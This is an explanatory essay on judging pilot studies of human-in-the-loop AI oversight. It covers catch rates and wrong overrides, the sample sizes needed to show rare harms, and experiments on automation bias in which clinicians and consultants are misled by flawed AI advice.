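# Judging Pilot Studies of Human-in-the-Loop AI Before Deployment

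## Human-in-the-loop controls and what a pilot of one measures

A human-in-the-loop control requires a person to review, approve or decide before an AI system's output takes effect. For example, a doctor signs off a reply to a patient that a language model drafted. A coding agent, an AI system that does programming work over many steps, waits for a developer to confirm a command before running it. A judge reads a risk score and then sets bail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the term to aviation, where the operator had to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people supply labels and feedback for training. The definition used here excludes people who label training data, because they do not review, approve or decide anything between an output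 and its effect.

Organisations often rely on a human in the loop to justify releasing an AI system, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The evidence that this control works is often a pilot, a small, early study that tests whether a system and its evaluation are workable before a larger study or a release. How much a pilot can show about harm depends on what the person in the loop does and what the study compares that person's work with.

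### Approval, monitoring and advice

A person whose approval a system needs has a different job from a person who watches the system and can stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a gate and the watcher a switch. To tell which role a person has, they imagine the person gone. If no output can then take effect, the person was in the loop. If the system carries on by default, the person was "on the loop", able to intervene but not necessary to the decision. On an older scale of automation levels, the two roles are adjacent. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the step between these levels is a change of kind, although it appears on the scale as one more increment.

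A single machine can give people different levels of control. In one example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

In a pilot, an approval requirement leaves a recorded human decision on every output, which an evaluator can later compare with the correct answer. Under a veto window, a missing veto may mean that the person reviewed the output and agreed, or that they never looked at it. Approval records have a weakness too, since a person who clicks "approve" on everything is still in the loop by definition. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone with the preparation and position to reduce the risk substantially, which excludes a person who approves outputs without checking them.

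People also use "human in the loop" for two arrangements with the roles reversed, and both satisfy the definition. In one, the AI proposes something, such as a drafted reply or a coding agent's command, and a person checks it. In the other, the person decides and the AI advises or checks, as when a judge sees a risk score or a radiologist reads a scan alongside a model's probability. If the human is removed from the first arrangement, the AI's proposal goes through with any errors intact. In the second, the AI can be removed, which leaves the person's unaided decision. A study of whether advice helps doctors therefore does not show whether doctors catch a model's mistakes, even if the doctors, the model and the scans are the same.

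In daily use, people can come to follow a system's advice so often that the arrangement is close to automation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, cites Durham Constabulary in England, which began using an algorithm in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where people rely this heavily on a recommendation, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. On that view, the officers were in practice checking the algorithm's decisions.

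### From an AI error to a harm, and back

Review prevents harm through a chain of events, and every link has to hold:

1. The AI produces a wrong output.
2. Something the reviewer can see indicates that it is wrong.
3. The reviewer notices the sign and reads it correctly.
4. The reviewer has the authority and the time to act.
5. The reviewer puts a right output in place of the wrong one before it takes effect.

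*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the conditions down in much the same way: whether the information is available, whether the overseer detects and interprets it, whether the overseer can act, and whether a workable intervention exists. It judges oversight as a whole by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

The links fail for different reasons. If a model's summary of a patient's record leaves out an allergy, a doctor who sees only the summary cannot notice the omission. Even when the evidence is available, a reviewer may miss an error through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Whether reviewers have the authority and time to act depends on their employer. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different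 levels of support, and advisers could formally override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. A better screen or a clearer explanation would have done little to help either group of staff.

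The catch rate is the share of AI errors that the reviewer detects and corrects, so it covers every link after the first. It can be mediocre even when each link is moderately good. If each of the last four links holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it held, the catch rate is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent.

Reviewers also cause errors. A wrong override is a case in which the reviewer replaces a correct AI output with an incorrect one. Write *e* for the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate, and *w* for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The share of wrong decisions after review is then

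*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

and review lowers the number of errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. Suppose an AI gets 50 outputs in 1,000 wrong and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, which removes 30 errors. Thirty wrong overrides among the 950 correct outputs, a rate of about 3 per cent, would cancel the whole benefit. If the AI gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong and the catch rate stays the same, six wrong overrides are enough, a rate of 0.6 per cent. So the better the AI, the less room a reviewer has for mistaken corrections.

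A missed cancer and an unnecessary recall for a second scan each count once in the formula, although the missed cancer does more harm. A review step can therefore reduce harm without changing the number of errors if it replaces serious mistakes with minor ones, and it can increase harm by doing the reverse.

### Pilots, silent trials and field trials

A study's size and purpose make it a pilot, whereas silent trials and field trials differ in whether the AI can affect live cases. A pilot may therefore be run in a laboratory, as a silent trial or as a field trial.

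Some pilots serve only to set the rule for when a person reviews an AI system's work. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a system in which one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it. Human experts judge outputs on a set of pilot tasks, and their judgements determine the minimum score for releasing an answer without further human review, as well as the number of attempts the system gets. If no attempt reaches that score, the task goes to a person.

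In a silent trial, also known as shadow mode, the AI runs on live cases, but the people who act on those cases do not see its output. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. The hospital logs the predictions, compares them with what happened to the patients, and learns how accurate the model is locally and how many alerts it would raise. It does not learn whether alerts would have improved care, or anything about the reviewers, because they had nothing to review.

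A field trial tests a system on real cases, with ordinary staff, in working conditions where it can affect what happens. One trial often discussed in the literature took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. Researchers randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula that uses age and criminal history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from about 1,900 cases.

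Their figures also show why it matters whether a study measures process or outcomes. A process measure describes how the work was done, such as the override rate, review time or the rated quality of notes. An outcome measure describes what happened to the people affected, such as an injury, a treatment failure or a cancer missed at screening. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 75.5 per cent when shown it. But when Ben-Michael and colleagues scored the decisions against whether arrestees miss court dates or commit new offences after release, the judge's error rate had not changed.

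Pilots rely on process measures because they are easy to collect and available early, but they are hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that few edits to an AI draft may mean that the draft was good or that nobody scrutinised it. Frequent overrides are also ambiguous. The same paper cites a study of AI systems that extracted hospital quality measures from patient records, in which nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors were due to human error. Someone has to establish who was right in each case before an override rate can be converted into a catch rate.

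### What the result is compared with

A pilot can compare the human-AI arrangement with people working alone, with the AI working alone, or with another form of review. Each comparison tests something different. The most common claim is that people with AI beat people without it, but that comparison tests only whether the AI helped.

In an invented example, people working alone get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the AI alone gets 40 wrong. A person reviewing the AI's outputs corrects 10 of its 40 errors but wrongly overrides 30 correct outputs, which leaves 60 wrong. The pair makes 40 fewer errors than the unaided person but 20 more than the AI alone. A pilot that measured only the pair and the unaided person would show 60 errors against 100, and readers might well conclude that the review works.

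Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI support, covering 8,723 readings in six settings. They scored each stated probability by how close it came to the truth. Assisted clinicians scored better than unaided clinicians in all six settings, although in two of them the gain was small enough to be chance. They scored worse than the model alone in all six. For these readers and models, then, the gain over unaided clinicians is not a sign that the clinicians were improving on the model. These were reader studies, not deployments, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once. The score also covers a single diagnostic label, so it doesn't measure the value of anything else a clinician might notice.

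The ranking of AI alone, people alone and the two together varies between settings. On a coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo present alongside the clinical data, the agent alone passed 0.67 per cent of tasks, people alone 18.89 per cent and the two together 31.11 per cent. A stronger agent could change that ranking without any change in the people. In Dane County, the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its advice, mostly because it would have led to bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. A pilot that includes only one comparator, either people alone or AI alone, therefore cannot show how the other would have performed.

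A pilot can measure the AI alone without letting it decide. In Dane County a judge decided every case, so when the judge demanded bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe what the arrestee would have done if released without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem. The share of arrestees who would have behaved well on release is, on average, the same in both groups, so it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's, and the effect of the advice can be estimated just as in any trial. For the PSA alone, the same data give a range instead of a single figure, because the PSA would have released some people whom the judge did not. The range was still narrow enough to show that the PSA did worse at predicting missed court dates and new violent offences.

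Of the possible comparators in a pilot, another form of review is the easiest to overlook. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case independently and that a second person break the tie when they disagree. The first person then doesn't have to tell good advice from bad. The paper claims that, in almost all practical applications with trained decision-makers, this arrangement outperforms one in which the AI advises a person. If that is right, an advisory arrangement could outperform both the unaided person and the AI alone and still be the wrong one to deploy.

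### Two meanings of "adequate"

In one sense, a pilot is adequate if it was well designed for its stated purpose. Readers can check this from the protocol, often before the first case, by looking at the claim the study is meant to support, any comparator it includes, whether it counts outcomes or processes, the number of reviewers and cases, and which results would lead to which decisions. A pilot meant to find out whether reviewers can use the interface, for example, does not need a comparator.

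It can also mean that the result predicts what happens in use, which good design does not guarantee. For example, Khosravi and Huo use a small pilot to decide which tasks people or the AI should redo alone, so that a limited budget does the most to settle whether the pair outperforms either one alone. They prove that a poor pilot makes the final estimate less precise but does not raise the chance of a false claim of success. The proof assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population the system will meet in deployment, but no proof can establish that next year's tasks will resemble this year's. Reviewers' behaviour may also change. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly confirm an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve. A two-week pilot with fresh volunteers could end before this sets in.

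Evaluators can state in a protocol that they assume pilot conditions will persist, but they can learn how often this assumption holds only from arrangements that organisations tested early and then continued to study in use.

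## What small samples can and cannot establish

Even if the conditions, reviewers and cases after deployment match those in the pilot, a small pilot leaves much uncertain, because serious harms are rare and a few hundred cases contain very few of them.

The earlier formula for wrong decisions becomes a formula for harm once each kind of wrong decision carries a chance of hurting someone:

harm per case = *e*(1 − *c*)*q* + (1 − *e*)*wr*

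The AI's error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the wrong-override rate *w* are as before. The new terms are *q*, the chance that an uncaught error causes harm, and *r*, the chance that a wrong override causes harm.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI drafts medication orders and a pharmacist approves each one. Two per cent of the drafts contain an error, and 1 in 20 uncaught errors harms a patient. If the pharmacist catches nothing, the harm rate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000 orders. If the pharmacist catches 90 per cent of the errors, it falls to 1 in 10,000. But if the pharmacist also wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct drafts, and 1 in 100 of those changes harms a patient, the rate nearly doubles, to just under 2 in 10,000. The rest of the example ignores these wrong changes, so it overstates the benefit of review.

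### Ten errors and no harms

A pilot of 500 orders would contain about 10 errors, though it could easily contain 4 or 17 by chance. Suppose there are 10 and the pharmacist catches 9. The estimated catch rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 55 per cent to nearly 100. If the true rate is 55 per cent, the harm rate is 4.5 in 10,000, more than four times the estimate. A pharmacist who catches only 70 per cent of errors in the long run will catch at least 9 out of 10 about 15 per cent of the time.

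Poor results are more informative, because a pilot of this size can expose a very bad reviewer even though it can't establish that a reviewer is good. If the pharmacist caught only 2 of the 10, the interval would run from about 3 to 56 per cent, and the hospital could rule out a 90 per cent catch rate.

All of this assumes that the hospital knows there were 10 errors, which requires someone other than the pharmacist to check all 500 orders, including the ones the pharmacist approved. Without that check, the hospital would not know about the missed error and would report that the pharmacist caught 9 out of 9. A larger number of errors would narrow the interval. If the pharmacist caught 90 out of 100, it would be about 82 to 95 per cent. At a 2 per cent error rate, finding 100 errors takes about 5,000 orders, unless the evaluators plant errors among the drafts.

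Counting harms instead of errors makes it even harder to tell a good pharmacist from a useless one. If the pharmacist catches no errors, each order has a 0.999 chance of causing no harm, so the chance that all 500 orders cause no harm is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. If the pharmacist catches 90 per cent of errors, that chance is about 95 per cent. Because a harm-free pilot is likely in both cases, someone who initially thought them equally likely should afterwards put the probability that the pharmacist is the good one at only about 61 per cent.

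Under the "rule of three", 3/*n* is an approximate upper 95 per cent bound on the probability of an event that has not occurred in *n* independent cases. If the event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

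After 500 harm-free orders, the bound is 6 in 1,000, six times the harm rate under the useless pharmacist. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 harm-free orders, and a hospital whose pharmacist catches 90 per cent of errors has about a 74 per cent chance of completing that many without a harm. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 harm-free orders. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a run is only 5 per cent, so a hospital that wants to show a rate that low in this way needs a true rate well below it, even if it collects the cases gradually through a staged release.

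### How large a trial would have to be

A trial can compare harm rates directly. With harm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in its two arms, the usual approximation for the number of orders per arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference is real. To distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, the trial needs about 10,600 orders per arm. At that size, one arm would have about 11 harms on average and the other about 1. With so few events, the formula slightly underestimates the orders needed, and an exact test would need somewhat more.

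That comparison is between a pharmacist who catches nothing and one who catches nearly everything. The difference between two plausible forms of review that a hospital is choosing between is much smaller.

| Catch rates compared | Harms per 10,000 orders | Orders per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 90% | 10 and 1 | about 10,600 |
| 50% and 90% | 5 and 1 | about 29,400 |
| 80% and 90% | 2 and 1 | about 235,000 |

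These figures treat every order as independent. In practice, orders are clustered by pharmacist, because they share that pharmacist's habits and often a ward and a set of drugs. If each pharmacist handles *m* orders, the trial has to be 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large, where *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between pharmacists. With *m* = 500 and *ρ* = 0.001, this factor is about 1.5, so each arm needs about 16,000 orders instead of 10,600, or 32 pharmacists with 500 orders each.

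Even a *ρ* of 0.001 matters for a rare harm. At an average of 1 harm in 1,000 orders, it means that the pharmacists' own harm rates have a standard deviation of about 1 in 1,000, as large as the average itself. It also means that one pharmacist's orders, however many there are, provide no more information than 1/*ρ*, or 1,000, independent ones. Past a certain point, the hospital learns more by recruiting another pharmacist than by collecting more orders from the same one. For the same reason, the interval of 55 to 100 per cent describes only the pharmacist who took part in the pilot and does not show how colleagues differ.

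### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose the hospital pilots two screen designs, with 500 orders and 10 errors on each, and that pharmacists really catch 90 per cent of errors with one design and 80 per cent with the other. On Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the smallest significant difference is 50 points, with 10 of 10 errors caught on one screen and 5 of 10 on the other. Any significant result will overstate the true 10-point difference at least fivefold, and it may favour the worse screen.

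In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a significant result that overstates the true effect a Type M (magnitude) error and one in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. For normally distributed estimates, significant results overstate the true effect by 12 per cent on average at 80 per cent power. The overstatement becomes serious below about 50 per cent power, and wrong signs become common below about 10 per cent.

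A sample that looks large can still be too small for the effect in question. A published study of nearly 3,000 respondents reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference of about 6.5 points or more could be statistically significant. Known influences on the sex ratio are mostly around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate would be eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19 per cent of the time. If it were 0.1 points, a significant estimate would be 77 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign almost half the time.

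In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) wrote that he would not typically use these calculations himself, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how firmly the original paper recommends them to everyone else. The disagreement matters less for pilots than it may seem, because the inflation comes from selecting results. A team that reports every estimate with its interval, significant or not, avoids it. But an organisation that proceeds after encouraging pilots and drops the others is also selecting, even if nobody calculates a p-value. Measuring how much AI results shrink between pilot and trial requires comparing the two.

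Inflated estimates do further damage when a team uses them to plan the next study. If the hospital relies on the pilot's 90 per cent catch rate, it will plan for about 10,600 orders per arm to compare its pharmacist with one who catches nothing. But the pilot's interval runs from 55 to 100 per cent, so the study could need between about 7,800 and 37,600 orders per arm. Kraemer and colleagues (2006) argue in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* that researchers who plan this way will most likely abandon studies worth doing and run the remaining ones too small. A pilot can by chance underestimate the effect, so that a useful intervention looks worthless, or overestimate it, so that the full trial looks smaller than it needs to be.

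Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) adds that the 95 per cent confidence interval from a pilot will typically include both benefit and harm. It cites Kraemer's advice to use only the control group's results from the pilot and to decide separately how large an effect would matter to patients. The hospital would therefore measure how often errors get through its current arrangement, and then ask clinicians what reduction would justify the change.

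*The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research* (Leon, Davis and Kraemer, 2011) lists what a pilot can examine: recruitment, randomisation, retention, assessment procedures and whether staff can carry out the new intervention. *Pilot Studies*, from the National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), a US funder of medical research, counts assessing a treatment's safety among the most common misuses of pilots, along with preliminary tests of the hypothesis and estimates of effect size. This guidance concerns clinical trials, but the arithmetic behind it also applies to studies of a pharmacist working with an AI. A pilot can show whether pharmacists have time to open the patient's record before they approve an order, but a larger study is needed to find out whether their approval makes patients safer.

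### Very low failure rates

Engineers who certify safety-critical software faced a more extreme form of this problem decades ago, when passenger aircraft were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that someone with no prior view who watches a system run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t*. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. By the same reasoning, after 500 harm-free orders in the hospital, there are even odds of at least one harm in the next 500 and a 95 per cent chance of at least one in the next 10,000.

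Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that testers running 10,000 copies of a system at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure if the system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The paper allows one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but that testers can run very fast. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is about 16 months.

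In a human-in-the-loop control, the AI is easier to test at scale than the person checking it. An evaluator can run the AI on a hundred thousand stored orders overnight and measure its error rate closely, provided that someone knows the right answers. The evaluator can't speed up the pharmacist in the same way, because reading faster would change the job being tested. The pharmacist's catch rate therefore stays uncertain long after the AI's error rate is well known. Even for the AI, doubt remains about whether the method of marking answers right or wrong is reliable, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed of software in general when simulated tests are easy to run, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

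The chance that the AI and the pharmacist both get an order wrong equals the product of their separately measured error rates only if their mistakes are independent. If the AI gets 2 per cent of orders wrong, and a pharmacist working unaided also gets 2 per cent wrong, that product is 4 orders in 10,000. Software engineers had made the same assumption of independence about programs written by separate teams, with a vote to settle disagreements. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three such programs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour of operation is about 1 in 100 million, but without that assumption it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

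Failures tend to coincide because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even when two programs are otherwise independent, if one fails on an input, that suggests the input is difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1 order in 10 is hard, and that the AI and the pharmacist each get 11 per cent of the hard orders and 1 per cent of the easy ones wrong. Each still gets 2 per cent wrong overall. But they fail together on 13 orders in 10,000, more than three times the 4 in 10,000 expected from multiplying their overall error rates, although neither has influenced the other. The AI's draft may also sway a pharmacist who reads it first. So the catch rate in the harm formula has to come from pharmacists checking the AI's actual errors.

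### What prior evidence can add

The usual defence of a small pilot is that nobody judges a system on a single test. A hospital also knows how its pharmacists trained and how similar arrangements have worked elsewhere, and Bayesian statistics can formally combine such knowledge with new data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much difference this can make. In its example, a dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three, which uses only the new data, gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the new dye's risk. An analyst who expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95 per cent sure beforehand that the risk was below 0.75 per cent, would get an upper bound of 0.11 per cent from the same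 167 patients, about sixteen times lower.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against deliberately cautious figures, because a cautious estimate of one risk can hide another. In the hospital, an evaluator might assume the worst plausible error rate for the AI, about 3.6 per cent after 10 errors in 500 orders. That makes the AI look worse, but it also makes the pharmacist look nearly twice as useful, since there are more errors to catch. The evaluator could then fail to notice wrong overrides that do more damage than the review prevents. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining cautious figures also compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5 per cent. Multiplying the upper limits for the AI's error rate and the pharmacist's miss rate gives about 8 harms in 10,000 orders, whereas working directly from the 1 uncaught error in 500 orders gives an upper limit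 of about 5.6 harms in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini accept the Bayesian method but expect less from it. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion about its chance of success, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes that is 6 in 7, which is encouraging but far below the assurance an airliner needs. They find that combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. The calculation also assumes that the new project is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted measure of similarity for software.

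The two papers are compatible because they deal with different amounts of prior knowledge and very different targets. Radiologists had a measured risk for a closely comparable dye, while the software engineers had a handful of projects and a requirement of one in a billion. For most human review, the rates that matter are closer to those for the dye, but as with the software, little has been measured. Suppose a second hospital had tested the same AI with similar pharmacists, who caught 45 of 50 errors. Pooled with the pilot's 9 of 10, that makes 54 of 60, and the interval narrows to roughly 80 to 96 per cent. If the second hospital's errors had instead been in doctors' handwritten orders, pooling would be much harder to defend, because an AI's mistakes may look nothing like a doctor's.

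Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said they had never set a universal limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the claim, how confident someone needs to be in it, and how much evidence they can feasibly gather. They also complained that industry had collected little hard evidence on whether its recommended practices worked.

### When the catch rate is an assumption

A model can produce precise results even when nobody has measured the reviewers' performance, by assuming a figure for it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) is a careful and open example. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps poor households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states with payment errors of 6 per cent or more of benefits will have to pay part of the program's cost. One way to reduce these errors is to have experienced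 staff check cases before benefits are paid.

The study used federal records of past payment errors to simulate three ways of directing those checks. In the first, a statistical model picks out risky cases for staff to search. In the second, an AI flags specific discrepancies for staff to confirm or dismiss. The third combines the two. Combined review brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions with high error rates below the threshold. Where review based on risk alone also got below the threshold, it typically cost about seven times as much as combined review.

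The simulation uses real payment errors but assumes how well the AI and the reviewers perform. The AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors that it flags. An ordinary check without a flag succeeds half the time and takes twice as long. False flags take up reviewers' time but never lead them to change a correct payment, so the model contains no wrong overrides. These assumptions build in part of the advantage of AI flags, as Chohlas-Wood acknowledges.

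Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time. When reviewers corrected only 60 per cent of flagged errors, combined review brought 24 jurisdictions below the threshold instead of 26. When ordinary checks succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the cost ratio fell from about seven to 2.8. Combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions in every test, which is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on any one of the tested figures. These tests are not evidence of what reviewers would do, and varying one figure at a time leaves out the case where the AI and the reviewers both fall short.

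Chohlas-Wood says it is an open question whether AI can find these errors reliably. The paper proposes first comparing AI flags with human assessments, then running pilots to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers handle flags in their normal work. The size of those pilots will matter because small samples leave wide uncertainty. If reviewers corrected 8 of 10 flagged errors, the confidence interval would run from 44 to 97 per cent, so the pessimistic figure of 60 per cent would remain possible. If they corrected 80 of 100, the interval would run from about 71 to 87 per cent, which excludes 60 per cent.

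## Laboratory experiments on people checking AI

Chohlas-Wood's simulation had to assume how well reviewers perform, but a laboratory experiment can measure it. The experimenter knows in advance which AI outputs are wrong, so nobody has to recheck every case to find the errors reviewers missed. Reviewers can also encounter as many errors in an afternoon as they would in months of ordinary work. The experimenter can randomly assign reviewers to see different advice or different screens. If the groups then perform differently by more than chance would explain, the advice or the screen is the cause.

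### Wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists rated each scan on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent.

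Nobody read the scans without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of those mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Differences of 37 to 60 points are hard to explain by difficult scans alone. Still, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

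Physicians trained in using AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious errors deliberately inserted. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted GPT-4o, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx reports scores of 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with flawed advice. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the effect of the errors, although AI-Rx attributes the drop to AI exposure. The trial had no untrained group, so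 the course may have helped somewhat.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants, some of whom worked without AI. For one task, the researchers deliberately chose a problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Unaided consultants got it right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60.0 per cent of those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. The two groups with GPT-4 also finished about 7 and 11 minutes sooner. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from these figures that the AI was worth using on this task only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes.

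### When the AI is better than the person

Other experiments use the AI's unaltered answers and compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The median scores were 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, and physicians using it would fall well short of that even if the true benefit were 8 points.

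The researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case with a carefully written prompt, whereas the physicians asked it whatever they liked. Some may therefore never have received an answer that would have scored 92 per cent, so the study does not show that the physicians rejected excellent answers.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a later trial that found a much larger gain. All 60 physicians had received training in AI, and those with access to a model scored more than 25 points higher than those without. Training may explain the difference between the two trials, but they also used different models, cases and participants.

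A larger experiment varied the quality of the AI. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks and randomly assigned them one of 13 language models or none. Experts graded the work on a seven-point scale. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 and people with AI about 4.3. Models trained with more computing power gave better answers on their own, and the best averaged above 6. Yet people scored around 4.35 whether they used the best models or weak ones.

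Merali concludes that people improved the weaker models' answers and degraded those of the strongest. The data do not fully support this conclusion, because the AI-only answers came from separate runs and nobody observed a participant lower an AI answer's score. Participants also worked with a chatbot and could ask for as much or as little as they wanted, which differs from reviewing a finished draft. In a summary posted online, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali acknowledges that the mechanism is unknown and that the experiment was not designed to reveal it. Readers of the summary noted that the averages for individual models are noisy, and one suspected that the flat line depends on two outliers. The lack of a detectable trend (p ≈ 0.85) does not prove that there is none.

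The results from Merali and from Goh and colleagues fit a pattern from older studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Adding people lowered performance when the AI alone was better, but the combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better. The AI systems in those experiments are now several generations old, but a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, also found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone.

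An example in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* helps explain the pattern. An AI diagnoses 90 per cent of cases correctly, and doctors on their own diagnose 80 per cent correctly. Suppose their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, the AI will be wrong and the doctor right in 80, and the reverse will happen in 180. A doctor who overrides the AI at every disagreement therefore removes 80 errors and adds 180. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to recognise which disagreements they are right about, perhaps because an examination of the patient revealed something that the AI never received.

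### Biased recommendations

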